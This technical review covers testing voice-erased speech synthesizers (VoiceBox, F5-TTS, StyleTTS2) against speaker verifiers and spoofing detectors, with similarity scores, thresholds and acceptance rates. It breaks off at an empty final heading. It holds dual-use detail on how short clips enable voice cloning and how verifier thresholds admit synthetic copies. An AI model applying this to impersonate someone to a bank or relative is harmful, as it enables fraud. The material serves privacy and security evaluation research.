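# Testing voice-erased speech synthesizers against speaker verification and anti-spoofing systems

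## Voice erasure, speaker verification and spoofing detection

Voice erasure, also called speaker unlearning, is the alteration of a speech synthesizer so that it no longer reproduces a particular person's voice. It is needed because text-to-speech models can copy almost any voice from a few seconds of audio, with or without the speaker's consent. Such a copy can deceive a relative on the telephone, or a service that checks callers' identities by voice. Khan, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, give telephone banking as an example of such a service. The software that checks identity is called a speaker verifier. A spoofing detector, which judges whether speech is genuine or artificial, can screen the audio first. A practical way to test an erasure is to run the altered synthesizer's imitations through both systems and count how many are accepted.

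### How a synthesizer copies a voice from a short clip

Earlier text-to-speech systems learned from clean studio recordings, and their output sounded much less like the target speaker when that speaker was not in the training data. A zero-shot synthesizer copies a new voice without further training. The user supplies a short recording of the voice, called the reference clip, and the text to be spoken.

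Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced an early example, VALL-E, in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. An audio codec (a program that compresses sound) first turns the reference clip into a grid of whole numbers, with 75 time steps per second and eight codes per step, so a three-second clip becomes a 225-by-8 grid. These codes preserve the speaker's identity and the room's acoustics along with the words. The first code in each step carries broad properties such as speaker identity, and the other seven add finer detail.

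A language model, the same kind of next-item predictor that generates text, then treats the clip's codes as the start of a sequence and predicts the rest. It learns the probability p(C | x, C̃), where C̃ is the codes of the clip, x is the speech sounds of the text and C is the codes of the new speech. It learned by continuing real recordings, which normally stay in the voice they start in, so the most likely continuation of the clip is more speech from the same person. The language model produces the first code for every time step, a companion model fills in the other seven, and the codec converts the finished grid into sound. Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English from more than 7,000 speakers and tested it only on speakers absent from that data.

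At no point does this procedure look up a name or fetch a stored voice. Everything particular to the speaker arrives with the clip.

Other designs pass the clip through a speaker encoder, a network that condenses it into a compact description of the voice. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) and *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) both use one, so the user doesn't need a transcript of the clip. Some current systems can use the clip either way. In *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026), the copies were closest to the original voice when the model received the clip both as a description of the voice and as speech to continue.

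Longer reference clips bring the copy closer to the original voice, up to a point. Researchers usually measure this closeness as speaker similarity, a score of at most 1 that a separate voice-recognition model computes from two recordings. In a small test with four speakers, *Alania-2* (2026) reports that similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds of reference audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a full minute, the Turkish synthesizer under test began to garble words. A voicemail greeting or a few sentences from a podcast are therefore enough to make a usable copy.

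### Why deleting the recordings does not help

When a person asks a company to remove their voice from its synthesizer, the obvious response is to delete their recordings and retrain the model from scratch. In most research on machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of particular data from trained models, this is the gold standard because a model never trained on the data cannot have learned from it.

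Removing a speaker's recordings from the training data hardly stops a zero-shot synthesizer from copying that speaker's voice. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model called VoiceBox on about 50,000 hours of speech, then retrained it from scratch without the recordings of ten chosen speakers. They gave both versions three-second clips of those speakers. The average similarity between clip and output was 0.708 for the original model and 0.687 for the retrained one. For comparison, genuine recordings averaged 0.66 across 100 same-speaker pairs and 0.09 across 100 different-speaker pairs. By this measure, the retrained model's copies resembled the clips about as closely as one real recording of a person resembles another.

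Continuing to train a finished synthesizer without the speakers to be erased takes less compute but works no better. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, did this to F5-TTS with ten speakers left out, and similarity for those ten went from 0.657 to 0.656.

Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*. A zero-shot synthesizer learns a general space of possible voices rather than tying each identity to particular training examples, and a clip of anyone's voice can be mapped to a point in that space. Their figures for an unaltered synthesizer, StyleTTS2, fit this explanation. In groups of fifteen, it copied speakers from its training data with a similarity of 0.88 and speakers from outside it with a similarity of 0.90. With a single speaker, the similarities were 0.88 and 0.85 respectively, so having been in the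 training data seems to make little difference.

If a model can imitate a person without having trained on their recordings, then making it behave as if it had never trained on them is too weak a goal, and erasure has to be judged by whether the model can still copy the voice. Kim and colleagues require the altered model to speak the text in some other voice when given a clip of the target speaker, whose voice is to be erased, and to copy the voice as before when given a clip of anyone else, called a retained speaker.

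To do this, their method trains the model further to answer the target speaker's clips with random voices. Lee and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust its internal signals while it runs, whenever the clip comes from someone who has opted out. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* that erasing one speaker with existing methods could bring back speakers erased earlier, so a check made on the day of an erasure can go out of date.

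### How a speaker verifier decides

A speaker verifier works in two sessions. In the first, called enrolment, the system records the account holder speaking. A neural network converts the recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice. The network is trained to produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same person and dissimilar ones for recordings of different people. The system stores the embedding under the account holder's name.

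The second session is the call. Someone claims to be the account holder and speaks, and the same network computes an embedding of the new recording. The system then compares the two lists, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a is the enrolled embedding, b is the new one, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their lengths. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The erasure papers calculate speaker similarity in the same way, using embeddings of the reference clip and the synthesizer's output. Some verifiers use other scores, such as a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the evidence is if the speaker is the same than if the speaker is different.

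The last step is always to compare the score with a threshold that the operator has chosen beforehand. The system accepts if the score exceeds the threshold and rejects otherwise (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020, *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*).

A similarity threshold is valid only for the network that produced the scores. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports similarities of 0.944, 0.866 and 0.766 between one synthesizer's output and its reference clips under three embedding networks. Lertpetchpun and colleagues used a network whose default threshold is 0.86. At that threshold, at least three quarters of the genuine same-speaker pairs that Kim and colleagues measured with another network would fail, because the upper quartile of those pairs' scores was 0.76.

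### False acceptances, false rejections and the equal error rate

A verifier can accept the wrong person (a false acceptance, or false alarm) or reject the right one (a false rejection, or miss). Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common.

In an invented example, ten calls come from account holders and ten from strangers who don't try to imitate them. The account holders score 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.69, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.41. The strangers score 0.55, 0.47, 0.38, 0.33, 0.27, 0.21, 0.16, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.03.

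| Threshold | Account holders rejected | Strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.60 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

At 0.50 the two error rates are both 10%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). The EER measures in one number how well a verifier tells people apart, and a lower EER is better.

The EER is useful for comparing systems but is a poor guide to how any one of them will perform in use. A bank that fears fraud might set the threshold at 0.60 and tolerate the complaints, while the maker of a smart speaker might prefer 0.40. Kinnunen and colleagues note that speaker verification researchers long ago replaced the EER as their main measure with ones that assign a weight to each kind of error. The EER also depends on who made the calls. The strangers in the example spoke in their own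 voices, so the 10% figure doesn't measure how the verifier would treat a synthetic copy of the account holder's voice. A verifier with an excellent EER may accept nearly every good copy, because its accuracy comes from its sensitivity to the features that the synthesizer reproduces.

### What a spoofing detector adds

A spoofing detector estimates whether a live human produced the recording from a call. Unlike a speaker verifier, which compares two recordings to establish whether one person made both, it has no enrolled voice to compare the recording with. Khan and colleagues describe traditional detectors as having a front end that extracts acoustic features from the recording and a classifier that uses them to label the recording genuine or spoofed. Newer detectors often learn both steps together. Besides synthetic speech, the attacks they are meant to catch include replayed recordings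 of the real speaker and voice conversion, in which software changes one person's speech to sound like another's.

The detector has its own score, threshold and two kinds of error. Its decision depends little on who is speaking. It should accept a stranger speaking naturally into the telephone, because the speech is genuine, and reject even a perfect synthetic copy of the account holder's voice.

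In the arrangement that Kinnunen and colleagues analyse, the detector acts as a gate. A recording that it rejects goes no further, and a recording that it passes goes on to the verifier. The caller gets in only if both accept, and from outside the pair looks like a single system that says yes or no. It can meet three kinds of caller:

- the account holder, whom both parts should accept;
- a stranger speaking in their own voice, whom the verifier should stop;
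- a caller playing spoofed speech, which the detector should stop, though the verifier may do so if the imitation is bad.

Adding the detector blocks more synthetic copies but also turns away more account holders. Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier alone would accept 80 of 100 synthetic copies and the detector lets through 20 of every 100. If their decisions are independent, as Kinnunen and colleagues assume for simplicity, 16 copies in 100 get past both. If the detector wrongly rejects 5% of account holders and the verifier rejects 10% of the rest, between 14 and 15 in every 100 cannot reach their own accounts.

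The spoofing detector also makes it harder to use a combined system to judge whether a voice has been erased. Speech from an altered synthesizer is still synthetic, so the detector may reject it whoever it sounds like. That rejection stops the attack but doesn't show whether the speech still sounds like the target speaker. Testers therefore have to record the verifier's decision separately, even for recordings the detector would block.

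### The test, and three standards of success

The test comes down to one question: after erasure, does speech made to imitate the target speaker still pass as that speaker?

To run the test, an evaluator enrols the real target speaker in a verifier and fixes the threshold. The evaluator then gives the altered synthesizer other recordings of the same person as reference clips and submits the resulting speech under that person's name. The share accepted is the spoof acceptance rate. Repeating the procedure with the unaltered synthesizer shows how large the problem was before the alteration. The stranger baseline, which is the rate at which the verifier accepts unrelated people as the target speaker, shows how low the spoof acceptance rate can reasonably go. In the invented example above, a threshold of 0.50 admitted one stranger in ten, so an erased synthesizer whose output was also accepted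 one time in ten would imitate the target no more successfully than an unrelated person.

Failed authentication is one of three standards for a successful erasure. A more common standard is low similarity. The four erasure papers discussed here all report the average cosine similarity between the reference clip and the output, and none gives a spoof acceptance rate at a threshold calibrated in advance. An average is easy to compute and to compare within one study, but it does not show how many recordings would clear a given threshold. The average can also fall because the speech is damaged. One method that Kim and colleagues tried reached a similarity of 0.179, but its speech was so damaged that a transcription program got 47% of the words wrong.

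The remaining standard is that people no longer recognise the voice. This is probably what most people who ask for erasure want, and it is the hardest standard to measure because it depends on who is listening. A mother, for example, knows her child's voice in ways a bank clerk does not. People also don't judge voices by cosine similarity, so a synthetic voice could score below a bank's verification threshold and still convince the mother if it kept the accent, rhythm and turns of speech by which she recognises her child.

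## Speaker similarity after erasure

Most of the evidence on voice erasure consists of similarity scores, which vary widely. One method reduced the similarity of one synthesizer's copies to about that of a stranger's voice, but removed less than a quarter of the similarity when another team applied it to a different synthesizer. The methods also differ in how much they damage the speech and how well they preserve other people's voices.

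### Training a synthesizer to answer in another voice

In 2025, Kim and colleagues introduced two erasure methods for VoiceBox, a synthesizer that fills gaps in speech. During training, VoiceBox receives a recording with a stretch masked out, along with its full transcript, and learns to turn random noise into the missing stretch. In use, the reference clip serves as the unmasked audio, and the model generates the rest in the same voice.

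To train the model to switch voices, Sample-Guided Unlearning joins a recording of the target speaker to one of a retained speaker, masks all of the retained speaker's recording and trains the model to reconstruct it. VoiceBox normally uses the audio on both sides of a gap, but in the spliced examples the gap is always at one end, so the model trains with context on only one side.

Teacher-Guided Unlearning generates its own examples. When VoiceBox receives text but no clip, it speaks in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, can therefore speak any sentence in a random voice. The altered model learns to produce the teacher's speech when it receives the target speaker's clip and the same text:

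θ⁻(x_f, y) ≈ θ(y)

Here θ is the original model, θ⁻ is the altered one, x_f is a clip of the target speaker and y is the text. About one training sample in five comes from a target speaker, and the rest come from retained speakers, whose voices the model is trained to copy as usual. Kim and colleagues chose random voices because an attacker could easily reverse a fixed disguise, such as a change of pitch.

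With ten speakers erased, Teacher-Guided Unlearning cut the average similarity between those speakers' clips and the output from 0.708 to 0.169, and Sample-Guided Unlearning cut it to 0.194. Retraining without the speakers left it at 0.687. The speech stayed intelligible after unlearning, with a transcription program getting 2.4% and 2.5% of the words wrong, respectively, compared with 2.1% before erasure.

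The two methods differed more in their effect on retained speakers. Average similarity for these speakers was 0.649 before erasure and fell to 0.631 with the teacher-guided method and 0.523 with the sample-guided one. Similarity was lowest for retained speakers who sound like a target. For retained speakers' clips that scored above 0.40 against some target's clip, average similarity was 0.637 with the unaltered model, 0.622 with the teacher-guided model and 0.411 with the sample-guided model.

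A similarity of 0.169 is within the range for real recordings of different people, though towards the upper end. Such pairs averaged 0.09, and three quarters of them scored 0.17 or less. The small excess over the average could be a trace of the target's voice, or it could come from something else that the clip and the output share, such as the acoustics of the recording, which VoiceBox tends to continue.

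The result held up when Kim and colleagues varied the conditions. Similarity fell to 0.164 with one speaker erased and 0.159 with three. For a speaker whose recordings had never been in the training data, it fell from 0.678 to 0.186. This matters because, as Lee and colleagues point out, most requests will probably come from such people. (They also state that methods of this kind cannot handle them, which the experiment contradicts.)

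The remaining similarity also depends on a setting that anyone running the model can change. At each step VoiceBox makes one prediction that takes account of the clip and the text and another that ignores both. It then exaggerates the difference between them:

prediction = (1 + α) × (with clip and text) − α × (without)

The targets' similarity rose from 0.169 at the default α of 0.7 to 0.265 at α = 0, even though similarity for retained speakers fell from 0.631 to 0.552. Testing only the default setting may therefore underestimate how much of the target's voice the altered model can still reproduce.

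### Steering a synthesizer while it runs

TruS, the method of Lee and colleagues, leaves the weights alone. They built it for F5-TTS, which turns noise into speech over a series of steps and passes its internal signals through a stack of layers at each step. First they run the synthesizer on one clip from each of 30 retained speakers and average the signals at every layer and step, which gives a prototype of an average speaker. When a target speaker's clip arrives, the system subtracts the prototype from the signals that the clip produces and scales the difference to length 1. This gives a direction S that points from the average speaker towards the target. TruS then weakens whatever part of the signal X lies along that direction:

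X′ = X − α (X · S) S

This α is a different quantity from the VoiceBox setting. A value of 1 would remove the component exactly. Lee and colleagues use 1.2, which pushes it slightly past zero, and skip the layers where the target's signals are already closest to the prototype. Steering every layer lowered similarity only a little further, from 0.477 to 0.462, and raised the word error rate from 3.25% to 3.71%.

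For ten speakers from the training data, TruS reduced similarity from 0.657 to 0.477. For ten speakers from outside it, TruS reduced similarity from 0.668 to 0.488, and the word error rate rose from 2.03% to 3.26%. The 0.477 is the lowest of three results for different prototype sizes, as prototypes of 10 and 50 speakers gave 0.535 and 0.525. Lee and colleagues measured similarity with a different embedding network from the one used for VoiceBox and published no scores for genuine pairs of recordings, so it is unclear how close 0.477 is to the score for two different speakers.

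They also applied both of the earlier methods to F5-TTS, working from the released code.

| Synthesizer and method | Target similarity | Retained similarity | Word error rate on target clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBox, unaltered | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| VoiceBox, Sample-Guided | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
| VoiceBox, Teacher-Guided | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |
| F5-TTS, unaltered | 0.657 | 0.678 | 3.36% |
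| F5-TTS, Sample-Guided | 0.106 | 0.290 | 3.70% |
| F5-TTS, Teacher-Guided | 0.510 | 0.549 | 4.03% |
| F5-TTS, TruS | 0.477 | 0.678 (assumed) | 3.25% |

On F5-TTS, Teacher-Guided Unlearning took 430 hours of training on two GPUs and still left a similarity of 0.510. The embedding network's scale cannot fully explain this score, because the same network gave the sample-guided output 0.106. F5-TTS may be harder to alter this way, or the method may have needed more tuning than a competing team gave it. Sample-Guided Unlearning suppressed the target speakers' voices, but also those of nearly all other speakers.

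Lee and colleagues assumed the similarity score for retained speakers in TruS based on the system's design. Because steering applies only to target speakers' clips, they reused the unaltered model's score for everyone else. This is correct only if the system recognises every target speaker's clip and never mistakes another person's clip for a target's.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried a simple recogniser of this kind on another synthesizer, StyleTTS2. Their filter replaced a reference clip with a stranger's whenever the original clip's similarity to any recording of a target exceeded 0.86. With a single target, the average similarity for retained speakers fell from 0.87 to 0.63, the same level as when the researchers replaced clips on purpose. The filter had evidently mistaken almost everyone for the target. Any method that acts only on certain people's clips needs a recogniser, although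 a better one would make fewer mistakes.

A test of TruS on acted emotional speech also shows why the score before erasure matters. The unaltered F5-TTS hardly copied these speakers' voices, with a similarity of only 0.217, so the fall to 0.131 after erasure is less impressive than the final score looks on its own.

### Erasing one, fifteen and a hundred speakers

Lertpetchpun and colleagues test how well erasure works as the number of targets grows. They retrain only the StyleTTS2 module that generates a numerical description of the speaker's voice and style. In half of the training examples, they replace a retained speaker's clip with a target's clip but keep the retained speaker's description as the correct answer. The module thus learns to respond to a target's clip with a description of someone else's voice.

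In their teacher-guided version, adapted from the VoiceBox method, the correct answer comes from a frozen copy of the original module. In their encoder-guided version it comes directly from a real recording of the retained speaker, which avoids passing on the teacher's errors. Either version can include an extra penalty, known as a triplet loss:

penalty = max(0, ‖z − z₊‖² − ‖z − z₋‖² + β)

Here z is the module's output, z₊ is the retained speaker's description, and z₋ is a target speaker's description. The penalty is zero only when the squared distance from z to z₋ exceeds the squared distance from z to z₊ by at least β, which is set to 0.3.

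Lertpetchpun and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen copy of a retained speaker is more similar to its reference clip than a randomly chosen copy of a target speaker is to its own. An AUC of 0.5 means the two sets of scores overlap completely, and 1 means they don't overlap at all. The quality scores below are a program's predictions, from 1 to 5, of how natural listeners would find the speech.

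| Speakers erased | Method | Target similarity | Retained similarity | AUC | Word error rate on target clips | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unaltered | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 2.72% | 4.27 |
| 1 | Stranger's clip substituted | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 2.57% | 4.29 |
| 1 | Teacher-guided | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 2.62% | 4.34 |
| 1 | Encoder-guided | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 3.00% | 4.29 |
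| 1 | Encoder-guided with penalty | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 7.86% | 3.38 |
| 15 | Encoder-guided with penalty | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 3.94% | 4.01 |
| 100 | Teacher-guided | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 2.80% | 4.33 |
| 100 | Encoder-guided with penalty | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 5.25% | 3.74 |

The second row is the most useful for interpreting the others. The researchers knew which clips came from the target and replaced them with clips of retained speakers, leaving the synthesizer unaltered. The resulting speech was in a different person's voice but still scored 0.63 against the target's clip, so 0.63 is roughly the score to expect from an unrelated speaker on this embedding network. Teacher-guided and encoder-guided training without the penalty reached 0.77, less than half of the way from 0.88 to 0.63.

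The headline result of 0.48 is well below the stranger's score, and I would not count the difference as extra protection.

An impostor gains nothing from speech that resembles the target no more than a stranger's does, and pushing the similarity score below that level nearly tripled the word error rate. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspect that the penalty pushes the module's output outside the range of natural voices, and that the rest of the synthesizer cannot process such output properly. With a single target from outside the training data, similarity fell further, to 0.44, and predicted quality dropped from 4.35 to 2.29.

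With 100 targets, erasure largely fails. The teacher-guided model copies targets almost as well as it copies other speakers, and even with the penalty the AUC is only 0.64. The researchers attribute this to crowding, because when many targets share the same space of voices, moving away from one can mean moving towards another.

The AUC has the advantage of using all the scores instead of two averages. It also needs no threshold, but this means it cannot show whether a verifier would accept the speech. Suppose every copy of a retained speaker scored 0.95 and every copy of a target 0.90. The AUC would be a perfect 1, yet all the copies would pass at this network's default threshold of 0.86. The AUC can also fall because a method damages the copies of retained speakers, even if the targets are well protected.

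### Randomness and resemblance to other targets

Kim and colleagues wanted to check that the substitute voices really varied, because a consistent substitute might help someone trace the original. Their measure is called speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting (spk-ZRF). For each test sentence it compares the altered model's response to a target's clip with speech that the original model produces from the text alone, in a random voice. A speaker verification network converts both into embeddings, and a standard function called softmax rescales each embedding into positive numbers that add up to 1. The measure treats these as probability distributions P and Q and calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

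JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The spk-ZRF score is 1 minus the average JSD. Kim and colleagues interpret a score near 1 to mean that the choice of voice is nearly random.

The measure can detect some broken models. The method that lowered similarity only by wrecking the speech scored 0.810, below the unaltered VoiceBox's 0.846. But the useful range is very narrow. Teacher-Guided Unlearning raised VoiceBox's score only to 0.871, and TruS raised F5-TTS's from 0.925 to 0.929. An unaltered F5-TTS, which copies voices freely, scores higher than the best erased version of VoiceBox, so comparing scores across studies is of little use.

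The spk-ZRF metric also does not compare the output with the target's real voice, which is what a verifier does. It may not even give higher scores for more varied voices. A model that always used one average-sounding voice could score higher than a model that chose voices at random, because an average voice tends to be closer to random voices than they are to one another.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues use Forget Set Similarity (FSSIM) to check for another possible failure, in which a clip of one target produces a different target's voice. FSSIM compares each output with the average embedding of every target other than the one whose clip prompted it. Avg-FSSIM takes the mean of these similarities and Max-FSSIM takes the highest, and both are averaged over all outputs. These metrics need at least two targets.

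With 15 targets from the training data, Avg-FSSIM was between 0.67 and 0.72 and Max-FSSIM was 0.91 for every method. Lertpetchpun and colleagues take the Max-FSSIM result as a sign that identities still leak in the worst case. But Max-FSSIM was also 0.91 for the unaltered model and for the substituted strangers, so it may be high mainly because almost any voice has a close match among 14 others on this network. Max-FSSIM also rises as the list of targets grows, because it is the highest of many scores, and with 100 targets it was 0.94 for the unaltered model.

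Max-FSSIM therefore gives weak evidence of leakage, though it shows that a low average can hide a close match. An earlier version of the same study, *Targeted Speaker Poisoning Framework in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Trachu, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2026), claimed strong privacy for up to 15 speakers. The revised version is more cautious, claiming effective suppression for that number and calling worst-case leakage an open problem.

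### What the erasure studies leave unreported

Besides omitting the spoof acceptance rate, the four erasure studies report no stranger baseline, equal error rate, spoofing detector results or detection cost for a combined system. They measure a target's similarity only against the clip that prompted the output, not against a separate enrolment recording.

Kim and colleagues (2026), who studied erasure requests that arrive one after another, come closest to using a threshold. They scored 200 pairs of real recordings, and the ordinary scores went as high as 0.32 for different speakers and as low as 0.46 for the same speaker. They counted an erasure as failed if the target speaker's average similarity exceeded 0.32. By that rule, Teacher-Guided Unlearning succeeded at first, with a similarity of 0.164, but failed after the next request, when the same speaker's similarity returned to 0.612. Because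 the rule uses a speaker's average, it does not show what share of recordings would be accepted.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues used the default verification threshold of 0.86 to run their filter and to interpret Avg-FSSIM. They also plotted the full distributions of similarity scores, so counting the target copies that scored above 0.86 would have taken little extra work. The count would have given a first, rough acceptance rate, although a default threshold cannot replace one calibrated on suitable recordings.

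As of October 2026, no known later erasure study reports these quantities. Some newer papers use the same terms but concern speech recognition, not a synthesizer's ability to copy a voice. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes how to stop a system from transcribing the words of people who have opted out, and *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) is about removing traces of particular speakers from speech recognition models.

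Research on protecting recordings before publication comes closer to an authentication test. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) describes a method that slightly alters a person's recordings so that a synthesizer copies the voice badly. The method leaves the synthesizer unchanged, so it is not erasure. Its stated goal is for a speaker verifier to reject the cloned speech when comparing it with the victim's own enrolment recording, but an erasure study could use the same criterion without changing its erasure method.

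## From a similarity score to an accepted caller

A verifier scores each recording separately and accepts the caller if the score is above the system's operating threshold. The acceptance rate therefore depends on the threshold, the embedding network that produces the scores and how widely the scores spread, so two altered synthesizers with the same average similarity can have very different acceptance rates.

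### What an average leaves out

Suppose, as an invented example, that after erasure the similarity scores of a synthesizer's copies follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Their mean m is 0.30 and their standard deviation s, a measure of spread, is 0.08. The share of copies that a verifier accepts at threshold t is then

share accepted = 1 − Φ((t − m) / s)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. A threshold of 0.40 is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the verifier accepts about 10.6% of the copies. A threshold of 0.50 is 2.5 standard deviations above it, and the verifier accepts about 0.6%. These are the odds for a single attempt, and a caller who can try again does better.

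The average copy fails at both thresholds. All the accepted calls come from the few recordings that score well above the mean, so the spread of scores matters too. A rival method with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.12 would look better if only averages were compared, but the verifier would accept the same 10.6% of its copies at a threshold of 0.40. At 0.50 it would accept 1.9%, three times as many as for the method with the higher average.

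A method can also fail for just one speaker. Suppose it erases ten speakers, and nine of them then have an average similarity of 0.15 while the tenth averages 0.65. The overall average is 0.20, which looks good, but the tenth speaker may have no protection.

Synthesis papers seldom publish the spread of their scores, but *F5-TTS-RO* (2025) does so for two Romanian versions of F5-TTS. One version averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.058, and the other averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.032. The best copy from the weaker version scored 0.92, above the stronger version's average. Both sets had a longer tail of low scores, with the worst copies more than four standard deviations below the mean and the best only about two above it. Scores after erasure could be skewed the other way, with a few high scores where the erasure failed.

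### Setting a threshold from a permitted error rate

An operator can set the threshold by deciding what share of strangers it is willing to accept, say 1%. It collects recordings of many people, scores every pair that comes from two different people, and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of those pairs exceed. It then scores pairs of recordings of the same person to see how many real customers that threshold would turn away.

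In *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization*, Gyeongmin Kim (2026) set thresholds for ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used embedding network, from permitted error rates. The experiment copied voices rather than erasing them, but it includes the acceptance figures that the erasure papers lack. In 6,000 pairs of different speakers, the average score was 0.100 and the highest was 0.554. Kim then tested synthetic copies of 147 people, with 100 sentences each and an average similarity of 0.419. For comparison, Kim also tested each person's closest match among the ten built-in voices of the same synthesizer, SupertonicTTS.

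| How Kim set the threshold | Threshold | Real speakers accepted | Copies accepted | Built-in voices accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of strangers accepted | 0.302 | 100.0% | 89.1% | 2.7% |
| Equal error rate (1.0%) | 0.410 | 99.0% | 51.7% | 1.4% |
| 1% of strangers accepted | 0.417 | 98.1% | 47.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% of strangers accepted | 0.527 | 95.1% | 11.6% | 0.0% |

The verifier accepts nine in ten of the same copies at one threshold and about one in nine at another. A copy can pass without sounding as much like the target as the real person does. The copies averaged 0.419, while a second genuine recording of the same speaker typically scored 0.680, yet about half the copies passed at the equal-error threshold.

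These are percentages of people, not recordings. Kim averaged each person's 100 scores and checked whether the average cleared the threshold, so 51.7% means 76 of the 147 people. With a threshold of 0.527, someone whose copies averaged 0.50 counts as safe, although some of the 100 recordings may well have passed. Because a caller needs only one accepted recording, an erasure test should count recordings individually.

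The results can also be used to check the bell curve in the invented example. Kim's confidence interval for the average implies a standard deviation of about 0.09 between people. With that spread, the formula predicts acceptance rates of 90%, 54%, 51% and 11% at the four thresholds, close to the measured ones. The bell curve fits the strangers much less well. One that matches their average and their 5% point would put only half as many pairs above 0.417 as Kim found, and only a quarter as many above 0.527. Very small acceptance rates, such as the 0.6% in the example, therefore have to be counted rather than calculated from a bell curve. Even a count can be unreliable, since the 0.1% threshold depends on only six of the 6,000 pairs.

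### Why a bank's threshold may be different

A bank has to decide which error costs it more, which the equal error rate doesn't take into account. Raising the threshold from 0.410 to 0.527 on Kim's verifier would cut the share of copies accepted from 51.7% to 11.6%, but raise the share of real speakers rejected from 1% to about 5%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what fraud costs the bank, how many of its calls are fraudulent and how many angry customers it can tolerate.

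Synthesis papers also use the term "equal error rate" for a different calculation. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk et al., 2025) explains that many studies score synthetic recordings against genuine ones, score genuine recordings against each other, and find the threshold at which the two error rates match. An equal error rate of 50% means the verifier cannot tell the copies from the real person, and 0% means some threshold separates them perfectly. The threshold in this calculation depends on the synthetic speech under test, whereas a bank fixes its threshold before the fraudulent call arrives. If the bank's threshold is lower than the synthetic recordings' scores, the bank could accept a voice-erased synthesizer even when its equal error rate is 0%.

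A default threshold may not suit the dataset being tested, and its false-acceptance rate may be unknown. Lertpetchpun and colleagues used 0.86, which comes from sample code in the model card for Microsoft's *WavLM-Base-Plus for Speaker Verification*. It appears there beside a comment that the best threshold depends on the dataset, and the card gives no false-acceptance rate for it.

A threshold of 0.86 may not be strict. At that threshold, the speaker filter that Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried accepted almost everyone as the target. The filter compared each clip with all of the target's recordings, so each clip had many chances to match, and the acceptance rate against a single enrolled voice would be lower. Still, the result suggests that strangers' scores on this network, which average about 0.63, have a long upper tail.

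### The same score on different networks

Kim scored the same synthetic recordings with three networks, one of them the network from the StyleTTS2 study.

| Embedding network | Average for built-in voices | Average for copies |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.129 | 0.419 |
| ResNet | 0.095 | 0.409 |
| WavLM-base-plus-sv | 0.703 | 0.837 |

An unrelated voice scores about 0.1 on the first two networks and 0.7 on the third, the WavLM network. Scores for unrelated voices and copies are also much closer together on the WavLM network. The average copy scores just below that network's default threshold of 0.86, while ECAPA-TDNN at its equal-error threshold accepts about half of the copies of people's voices. Someone who tested only with the WavLM network at its default threshold could conclude that these copies pose little danger.

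The networks also differ in how well they distinguish real people. Carbonneau and colleagues compared seven networks on recordings of 42 English speakers. WavLM-base-plus-sv had the highest average equal error rate, about 5%, while ECAPA-TDNN's was about 0%. A weaker verifier must either accept more strangers or reject more customers. If it accepts more strangers, it will also accept more calls made with a synthetic copy, even when erasure has left the copy no closer to the customer's voice than a stranger's is.

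Scores from different erasure studies cannot be compared without reference scores from real speakers. In the VoiceBox study, Kim and colleagues found average scores of 0.66 for the same speaker and 0.09 for different speakers. A copy scoring 0.48 there would be worrying, because it is about two-thirds of the way from a stranger to the real speaker. In the StyleTTS2 study, a substituted stranger scored 0.63, so a copy scoring 0.48 would resemble the target less than a stranger does, which is lower than necessary.

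The VoiceBox reference sample has 100 pairs of each kind, which is enough to show where the scale begins and ends but too few to set a strict threshold. If a bank allowed one false acceptance in a thousand, a sample that size would probably include no stranger who scored high enough to show where the threshold should go.

### What TruS's 0.477 implies

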